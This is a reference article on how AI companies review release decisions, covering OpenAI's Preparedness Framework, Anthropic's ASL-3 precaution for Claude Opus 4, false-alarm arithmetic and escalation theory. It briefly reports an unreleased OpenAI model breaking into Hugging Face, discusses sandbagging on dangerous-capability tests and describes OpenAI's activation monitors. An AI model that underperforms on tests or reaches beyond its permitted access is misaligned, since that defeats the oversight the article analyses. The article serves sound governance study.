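# Layered Review of AI Release Decisions: Screening, Escalation and Reversal

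## How an AI release passes through several reviewers

Before an AI company releases a new model to customers, several groups usually review its risks in turn. Specialists first study the results of automated tests, then executives and sometimes a board committee review the model. Outside evaluators and governments sometimes take part. Layered review developed in the 2020s around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because their developers came to believe that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack.

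A release decision determines whether a company makes a model or feature available, to whom, and under what conditions. Further training and use inside the company can require a similar decision. The reviewers can refuse the release, hold it until the developers meet certain conditions, allow it with limits (for example, only to customers whose identity the company has checked), or allow it in full. The last two can differ only in degree, since a model that anyone can use but that declines advanced hacking requests is, strictly, a limited release.

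In screening, a company applies quick, inexpensive tests or questions to every case to decide which ones need a closer look. An early rejection is a first-stage finding that a release should not go ahead as proposed, whether it turns out to be a final refusal or only a hold. Escalation passes a case to a reviewer with more time, access, expertise, independence or authority. A reversal is a later decision on the same release that contradicts an earlier one, and it is called an overruling when a reviewer with higher authority imposes it.

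An outsider can learn little from a reversal alone. The later reviewer may have had better information, or may have been biased towards release for reasons unrelated to the risk. The reversal may also reflect inconsistency between reviewers, who would have disagreed even with the same file in front of them.

### Two errors, and why they fall to different people

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the reviewer refuses or holds a release that would have been acceptable. In a missed danger, the reviewer clears a release that they should have refused or held. False alarms waste money and time and keep useful tools from people who would have used them well, while missed dangers can lead to deaths.

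With the same evidence, a reviewer can reduce missed dangers only by raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Let *p* be the probability, given that evidence, that the release is dangerous. Let *M* be the loss from a missed danger and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Releasing has an expected loss of *pM* and holding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, so holding is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should hold any release with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, so most of the releases held could well be harmless.

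Better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, but it is slow and expensive to get, which is the main case for having several reviewers. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, of which 5 are dangerous. A cheap test flags all 5 dangerous releases and 30 harmless ones. Specialists then study only these 35, at about a third of the cost of studying all 100, and clear 27 of the harmless ones. The company ends with three false alarms and no missed dangers. This works only if the cheap test catches nearly every dangerous release, because the specialists never see the ones it misses.

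Whoever signs off on safety will take the blame for a disaster and has little reason to mind a delay. The team that built the product feels every week of delay and may never meet the people a missed danger would hurt. One person asked to prevent both missed dangers and needless delays would have to argue against themselves, so companies tend to have one group raise safety concerns and another weigh them and make the final decision.

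### One model's path through OpenAI's chain

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published its rules for this process in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version dated 15 April 2025 covers three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety work.

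This example covers only the biological risk of a new model that OpenAI plans to sell to the public. The framework applies to this model because it covers every frontier model meant for outside customers. It would also apply to a sufficiently advanced agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that only OpenAI's staff will use. It can also apply to an old model if the company now wants to let customers retrain it or to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company who review the evidence on risk and recommend whether to deploy.

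The model first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score that suggests the model may have become too capable to release without further protection. The biology tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best software tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

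OpenAI says it wants these tests to have high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, so low recall leads to missed dangers. Precision is the share of flagged models that are actually dangerous, so low precision leads to false alarms.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how SAG interprets them. SAG then has three options:

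1. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold. In biology the lower threshold, "High", means that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. SAG then recommends that the company put matching safeguards in place and test them, if it has not done so already.
2. It can find that the model has not crossed a threshold. If the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, SAG may recommend no further action.
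3. It can ask for a "deep dive" when it needs more evidence. This might mean experts trying to draw dangerous help out of the model, studies in a real laboratory, or tests by an outside organisation.

SAG does not have to follow the scores mechanically. OpenAI describes SAG's finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This is sensible because a proxy can be rough, but it also means that two careful groups could read the same Capabilities Report and reach different findings.

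If SAG finds that the model has reached High, the model can still be released, but the discussion moves from what it can do to the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, automatic classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users and limits on who gets access. OpenAI's staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, the residual risk and any limitations of the information.

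SAG reads this report alongside the first one. It also considers what models of similar ability from other companies already make possible, and what protections those models have. It can then recommend deployment, ask for further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend other conditions or stronger measures.

That list does not include a flat refusal. At this level, a release can be held or limited, and OpenAI adds that SAG will try to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The rules are stricter for a model that reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", which means a new kind of threat without ready precedent. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

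SAG sends all its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the CEO or someone the CEO designates. That person makes the final decision on whether to release and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. The board of directors sits above the CEO and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. An earlier OpenAI safety update described the same division of roles between SAG, company leadership and the board.

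For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for deploying. Developers usually publish this information in a system card, a document released with the model. A system card contains the case for a release that went ahead, so a model that the company permanently withheld may never have one.

### Who can stop a release

SAG has little formal power, although it looks central to this process on paper. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the rotating chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

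Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI states explicitly that SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a release by not finishing its work. There is a fair argument for this rule, since somebody has to be accountable for the decision, and an advisory group that could stall indefinitely could veto a release without giving reasons. But the CEO, who has the strongest commercial reason to release, picks the reviewers and can go ahead without them. The CEO also decides how much weight to give SAG's recommendation, unless the board steps in.

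Two other rules affect reversals. OpenAI can ask SAG for an urgent "fast-track" review when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, such as after a sudden change in what the company understands about a model's safety. A delayed product launch does not qualify. OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it announces the change publicly, and if its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Under this rule, OpenAI could release a model that SAG had earlier held back, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model itself.

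Under these rules, that leaves the board as the only check that the CEO does not appoint. Its committee, which can delay a release, was not independent at first. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of security, Matt Knight, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024). Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days. OpenAI then announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

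It is unknown whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release, and Kolter declined to say in November 2025. The committee may never have found cause to object, may have objected without success, or may have held back several models without announcing it. OpenAI keeps internal records of the reports that SAG receives and of SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Outsiders have no such right, so they cannot count how often a higher reviewer at OpenAI has overruled a lower one. This serious gap is why so much of the evidence on reversals has to come from other fields.

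### The rewrite that began in 2026

OpenAI has since announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards for training and deployment together. It gave two reasons: an unreleased OpenAI model under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

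OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the one to read. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time and linked to the 2025 framework as the standard it had applied.

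Review is fairly clearly moving earlier, from release to training. At the end of September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full written argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

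OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model advances to each stage, from research to internal use to outside release. The determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. That wording is looser than the 2025 text, under which SAG receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model. The difference could reflect a change in SAG's role or just a hurried summary, and only the text of the new framework would make clear which.

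One part of the new system is already a small chain of reviewers. As OpenAI described it in August, lightweight detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible trouble to slower, more powerful automated investigators. If these identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Unresolved doubt here leads to a pause, whereas in the release chain the CEO can resolve a doubt either way.

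Accounts differ on who now does the underlying assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### From ethics committees to legal duties

Technology companies were already reviewing AI products in the late 2010s. Microsoft had an internal advisory committee on AI ethics, called Aether, and Google began reviewing projects against the AI principles it published in 2018. Both companies were mostly concerned with fairness, privacy and how customers might use a product. Neither had capability thresholds that would put a release on hold.

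AI developers began adopting thresholds in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits in advance to stronger protections once its models reach stated levels of ability. OpenAI's rival Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the predecessor of the 2025 text. OpenAI used the framework to create SAG and the preparedness team and to tie limits on deployment and development to levels of risk, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The companies also borrowed from each other, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's.

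Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting held in 2024. These were voluntary promises, and a company could rewrite its own whenever it liked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observed that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account and writes them into reporting requirements.

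OpenAI responded to the new laws with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The document serves as the safety framework that OpenAI needs under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary of its safety rules under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow that code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI announced the document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

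The legal document covers smaller-scale harms than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while the framework starts at thousands of casualties. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had moved out of the framework in 2025, though the company describes its work on assessing that risk as exploratory. OpenAI is more explicit than before about how it balances the two errors. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, and so accepts false alarms about capability to avoid missing dangers.

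The chain of reviewers has changed much less. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides, so the CEO or a delegate still accepts the residual risk. The main addition is the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

A new documentation requirement is more useful for studying reversals. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it now documents why they are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. For models under the EU's rules, it must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or further training that changes the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether the report needs updating.

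## Screening: what the first tests decide and what they miss

A screen consists of a measure, a trigger set in advance, and a default for every case that does not meet the trigger. The measure can be a test score or a set of questionnaire answers. The default deserves the most attention because most cases end there and nobody looks at them again.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a simple example. Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. Under this version, staff compared each new model with the last one that had gone through full testing. They ran the full tests again if either of two conditions held:

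- The new model's performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would normally deliver.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no better way to measure these gains.

If neither condition held, no further testing was necessary. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for the policy, could still order it.

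If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could have released a series of models, each three times "bigger" in this sense than the last, without ever running the full tests. Because the comparison is with the last fully tested model, the second threefold step counts as a ninefold increase and triggers the full tests.

OpenAI also screens models when it decides which ones the framework covers. It ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already found to be below the High threshold, or trains a smaller model to imitate it. The exception is when there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly, but this exception only applies if someone notices signs of the increase.

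### Ruling danger out and establishing it

Most first-stage tests can give good evidence that a model is safe but only weak evidence that it is dangerous. For example, a person who cannot answer textbook questions about virology is very unlikely to be able to make a virus, but one who can answer them may still lack the laboratory skills to make one.

OpenAI makes this distinction in its Frontier Governance Framework. It writes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. These evaluations test for dangerous abilities, so passing is a cause for concern. Anthropic uses the terms "rule-out" and "rule-in" in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A model that misses the target on a rule-out test is below the threshold of concern. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed that threshold, so it requires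 consistent success on harder tasks and typically involves trials with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests because rule-in tests are much harder to run.

A quiz can be excellent for ruling out danger but nearly useless for confirming it. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a quiz gives a high score to 99% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones. A low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to under 1%, while a high score raises it only to about 26%.

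Real biology quizzes seem to behave similarly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight AI companies. They found that a low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, while a high score was "highly ambiguous". Models had also reached the top of most public benchmarks within about two years, and once every new model scores high on a test, it can no longer be used to rule out risk.

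Low scores can mislead as well. A model might deliberately do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Where this is a concern, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored. Testing the wrong version of a model can also understate what it can do. On one virology task, Anthropic tested variants of its models without the training to refuse harmful requests, expecting these to show the worst case, but the final versions, with that training, scored higher.

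### When a test settles nothing

A company needs to decide how to treat test results that neither establish danger nor rule it out. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, an inconclusive result counts as a positive.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff running the full tests had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even if outsiders later improved it. They had to map the likely routes to harm, test the model without its safety mechanisms, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help from it, and forecast how its scores might rise before the next round of tests. If they could not show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

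The burden of proof therefore shifts between the two stages. A model that shows no sign of a large improvement at the preliminary stage needs no more testing, while a model at the full stage gets stronger protections unless there is convincing proof that it is safe. This design works only if the preliminary screen catches nearly every big jump in ability. OpenAI's governance framework acknowledges that the company has followed the same rule in practice.

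### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the rule to raise its safeguards in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

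The biology tests in the Anthropic system card gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable at 2.8× uplift or less; significant added risk at 5× or more | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
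| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | Viable design that evades several screening methods | Managed one half or the other, never both |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53×. Every participant made at least one error that would have caused the plan to fail.

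That result is below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. This caution seems right because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the same score for the Claude group would have meant an uplift of 3.15×.

The upper line is harder to interpret because, as Ho and Berg pointed out, a fivefold improvement on 25% would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. If scores stop at 100%, this trial could have cleared the model but could not have shown that it was dangerous.

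On the first virology task, Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. Anthropic said the result increased its concern but did not treat it as proof. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic acknowledged that these tests could not show how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how uplift in a written exercise translates to real-world uplift. Its own tests covered only biology. For chemical risks it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes, and for nuclear and radiological risks on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results.

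*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model under that standard. The company was still evaluating the question and might go back to ASL-2. In its public announcement, Anthropic described this as erring on the side of caution.

The rule left considerable room for judgment. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the middle zone on both. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×, and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to the previous model. Anthropic concluded that it remained below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. That may well have been correct, but someone had to judge whether the evidence as a whole was good enough, because "cannot rule out" did not mean that any single unresolved test would count as a positive.

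### What the precaution cost

The precaution did not stop the release. After its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for the next model whether or not tests showed they were needed, so the safeguards were ready at launch.

Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material in both requests and answers, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, which Anthropic called inevitable, and they add "moderate" computing costs. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from them. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Staff who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval, and the company began limiting how much data could leave its secure systems. By then 5.2% of its employees worked in security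 or related roles, just above the 5% minimum it had expected the standard to require.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to do all this alone and "at reasonable costs". This is the company's assessment of its own decision, but it is plausible. The phrase refers only to the company's operations, not to the burden on biology researchers whose questions were blocked.

The precaution was supposed to leave the question of risk open only for a while, but the question stayed open. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had anticipated something like this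 in a footnote to the 2025 policy, where it warned of a "substantial period" in which it could neither show danger nor rule it out. During such a period the rule flags every leading model, so the test no longer helps to distinguish them.

### The objection from false alarms

Critics of a "cannot rule out" rule can fairly say that it will hold or restrict many releases that would have done no harm. How many depends partly on the test and on how common dangerous releases are, and people tend to overlook the second factor.

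Suppose a company receives 100 proposals for new releases, of which 20 are unsafe. Its screen flags 90% of the unsafe proposals and 20% of the safe ones, and the company refuses everything the screen flags. It refuses 18 unsafe proposals and 16 safe ones, 34 in all. It clears 66, of which 2 are unsafe. Nearly half of the refusals are false alarms, although the screen classifies 82 of the 100 proposals correctly.

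With the same screen, the results change a great deal as the share of unsafe proposals changes:

| Unsafe proposals per 100 | Refused | False alarms (share of refusals) | Unsafe but cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 10 (18%) | 5 |
| 20 | 34 | 16 (47%) | 2 |
| 5 | 23.5 | 19 (81%) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 19.8 (96%) | 0.1 |

(The fractions are averages over many batches.) In general, if *u* is the share of proposals that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe proposals that the screen flags, and *f* the share of safe proposals that it flags, then the share of refusals that are false alarms is *f*(1 − *u*) / [*su* + *f*(1 − *u*)]. When *u* is small enough, safe proposals so outnumber unsafe ones that even a modest *f* makes most refusals false alarms.

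A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a screen is bad or a reviewer is overcautious. If a company's developers rarely propose anything dangerous, most of its early refusals will be mistakes, and a higher reviewer could be right to overturn most of them.

Defenders of the rule reply that the two errors are not equally harmful. Suppose that, in the case with 20 unsafe proposals, a missed danger is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the total harm is 16 + 2*r* if reviewers follow the screen, 20*r* if they approve everything, and 80 if they refuse everything. The screen is better than approving everything whenever *r* is above about 0.9, so even someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should want it. But once *r* exceeds 32, refusing all 100 proposals is less harmful than relying on the screen, because the harm from the two unsafe proposals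 it clears outweighs the benefit of clearing 64 safe ones. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, as in the earlier illustration, the screen would have to catch about 97% of unsafe proposals to be worth using on its own.

The reply is strongest when a positive result leads to a response that causes less loss than refusal. If safeguards would remove the danger with a tenth of the loss, the company should be willing to use them at a much lower probability of danger, roughly 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. Anthropic was broadly in this situation with Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg doubted that the existing tests gave strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought the precaution "largely justified", because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

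The argument for taking precautions without proof weakens as they get more expensive. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because it expected that safeguards at its higher levels might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It also cited the political climate and the ambiguity of its tests. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but found that "we could not rule it out" did little to persuade the rest of the industry. A company can reasonably take a precaution without proof, but it will struggle to convince competitors to do the same.

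Letting the developer decide what counts as "ruled out" is also a problem. Ho and Berg noted that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport dangerous abilities, because a worrying result brings extra work. They would trust tests by outside bodies more. Of the eight companies they examined, Anthropic published the most about its biology tests, and four had released no information about whether they ran any.

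### Screening ordinary product launches

Most AI releases carry much less risk than a new frontier model. A large company may change hundreds of features a year, and few of those changes could seriously hurt anyone, so most fall in the bottom rows of the table above. The company usually starts by screening them with a questionnaire or a short list of triggers.

Microsoft has run a review programme called Sensitive Uses since 2019. Employees must report a project if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (such as a job or a loan), cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists then review these projects and advise the team, which may have to add protections or drop the idea. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 submissions since the programme began, nearly 300 of them in 2023. These figures indicate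 the reviewers' workload, but to judge the screen, an outsider would also need to know how many projects Microsoft refused and how many projects employees should have reported but didn't.

Details of refusals are rare. The Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin collected several in *Money, mimicry and mind control* (September 2021), based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination by race and gender. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IBM rejected a client's request for facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings, because its reviewers thought manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy. Microsoft approved its voice-imitation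 software with restrictions, including checks that the people imitated had consented.

Panels of executives or other senior staff made all of these decisions, so they are better examples of early human judgment than of low-effort screening. The companies also chose which cases to discuss, and a firm is more likely to describe a refusal that makes it look careful than one it came to regret. Still, their reasons differ from those in the frontier frameworks. Google's reviewers could not satisfy themselves that the lending system would be fair, and nobody needed to show that it would reach a capability threshold. This is close to a "cannot rule out" rule without the numbers.

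Meta has gone furthest towards automating this work. In May 2025, citing internal documents, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it was released. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

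Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. As described, this is ordinary triage, and human reviewers who spend their days on trivial changes may well miss serious ones. But the documents that NPR saw also showed Meta considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it was automating only low-risk decisions.

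The audits matter more than the percentage because, whether a person or a machine clears a launch, the company learns that it was a mistake only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the cause. Most of the missed dangers in the last column of the table therefore go unseen. Meta could estimate them by having experts re-examine a random sample of cleared launches without seeing the automated decision, but it would have to keep enough experts to do this. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation and had told staff that automation had reduced the need for those jobs.

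## Escalation: which decisions go up and what the higher reviewer knows

When a screen flags a case, the company passes it to a higher reviewer and expects a better decision. The higher reviewer may have weeks to spend on a file that the screen processed in minutes. They may have deeper access to the model, such as a version that never refuses. They may know more about the subject, or be more independent of the people who want the launch. They may also have the authority to make the final decision.

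Time, access, expertise and independence can each improve a decision, while authority only determines whose view prevails. A chief executive who reads a two-page summary of a virology trial has more authority than the virologist who ran it but knows less about the risk. The executive may still be the right person to decide, because a release also involves customers, costs and legal duties. But if the two disagree about how dangerous the model is, rank is no reason to favor the executive's view.

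### Passing up the hard cases

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why organisations pass problems upward. In his model, teaching every worker to solve every problem would cost too much, so front-line workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists, who learn the rare ones. Suppose 100 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. They pass up 20 problems a day, and if each takes a specialist a quarter of a day, five specialists are enough. If the workers could solve only 60%, the company would need ten.

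Garicano's model describes well how a large company handles routine product changes. But workers in the model know when they are stuck, while a screening test gives no sign that it has missed a danger. This kind of escalation therefore works well when the first reviewer is unsure, but poorly when the first reviewer is confident and wrong.

Garicano also found that when asking for help becomes easier, front-line workers learn less and ask more. If a company makes escalation very easy, its first-stage reviewers could lose the skill to recognise a serious case.

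### Who really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate consider several projects, some disastrous. If the boss has studied the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate has studied them, the boss follows his recommendation, because overriding it without information would be worse. If neither has, they do nothing.

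Let *E* be the probability that the boss has studied the projects and *e* the probability that the subordinate has. The boss really decides with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If an executive understands one release file in ten and the specialists advising the executive understand nine in ten, the specialists really decide 81% of cases. In another 9%, nobody understands the file. Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens in those cases, but a company that has already set a launch date may go ahead anyway.

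Whether the boss should defer to her subordinate depends on how closely their aims match. If *B* is the boss's benefit from her favourite project, and *a* is the probability that the subordinate's favourite suits her too, her expected benefit (before subtracting the effort of studying the projects) is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*. A brilliant adviser with different aims has a high *e* but a low *a*. It therefore matters who writes the report that the executive reads. If the product team drafts it, that team may have most of the real authority, even if the company's rules give the final decision to the executive.

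Aghion and Tirole also found that a boss who intervenes more gets less effort from subordinates, who see little point in studying a question if she will probably overrule them. Safety specialists could respond the same way. If executives often overrule them, their reports may get thinner, which would make them easier to overrule. An outsider who read the file might conclude that the specialists never had a strong case.

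### Second looks at approvals and at refusals

Adding a second reviewer can make releases safer or more dangerous, depending on which cases that reviewer sees. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a "hierarchy", where a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, with a "polyarchy", where one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

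Their comparison applies directly to the earlier example of 100 proposals, 20 of them unsafe, with a reviewer who flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones. The table adds a second reviewer who is either just as good or much better, flagging 98% of the unsafe proposals and 5% of the safe ones.

| Arrangement | Second reviews | Safe proposals released (of 80) | Unsafe proposals released (of 20) |
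|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| Equal second reviewer sees approvals; both must approve | 66 | 51.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal second reviewer sees only refusals | 34 | 76.8 | 3.8 |
| Better second reviewer sees only refusals | 34 | 79.2 | 2.36 |
| Better second reviewer sees only approvals | 66 | 60.8 | 0.04 |

In the fourth row, unsafe releases rise from 2 to 2.36 even though the second reviewer is excellent. The first reviewer refused 18 unsafe proposals and mistakenly cleared 2. The second reviewer never sees those 2 and lets through 2% of the 18. A second review of refusals alone can correct false alarms, but it cannot reduce the number of unsafe releases, however good the second reviewer is.

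That may still be worth doing. The better reviewer approves 15.2 safe proposals that would otherwise be refused, along with 0.36 unsafe ones, so the benefit outweighs the harm unless a missed danger is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. With two equal reviewers, the break-even ratio is about 7. The company should give refusals a second review below that ratio and require two approvals above it. At the ratio of 99 used earlier in this reference, even the better reviewer does more harm than good by looking only at refusals.

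All these figures assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is a strong assumption because people who read the same report tend to miss the same things. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise. If both must approve, the company releases 1.1 unsafe proposals instead of 0.2. If the second reviewer always copies, the second review changes nothing. A higher reviewer with new tests, or at least a different background, is therefore more useful than another careful reader of the same file.

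### Why appeals can find mistakes, and when they stop

A refused team usually has some say in whether its case goes to a higher reviewer. The legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that giving the losing side this choice can be a strength. People who lose in court often know whether the judge made a mistake. An appeal costs money, and a good appeals court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. Losers with good cases therefore appeal and the others give up, so the court can spend its time on decisions that are probably wrong.

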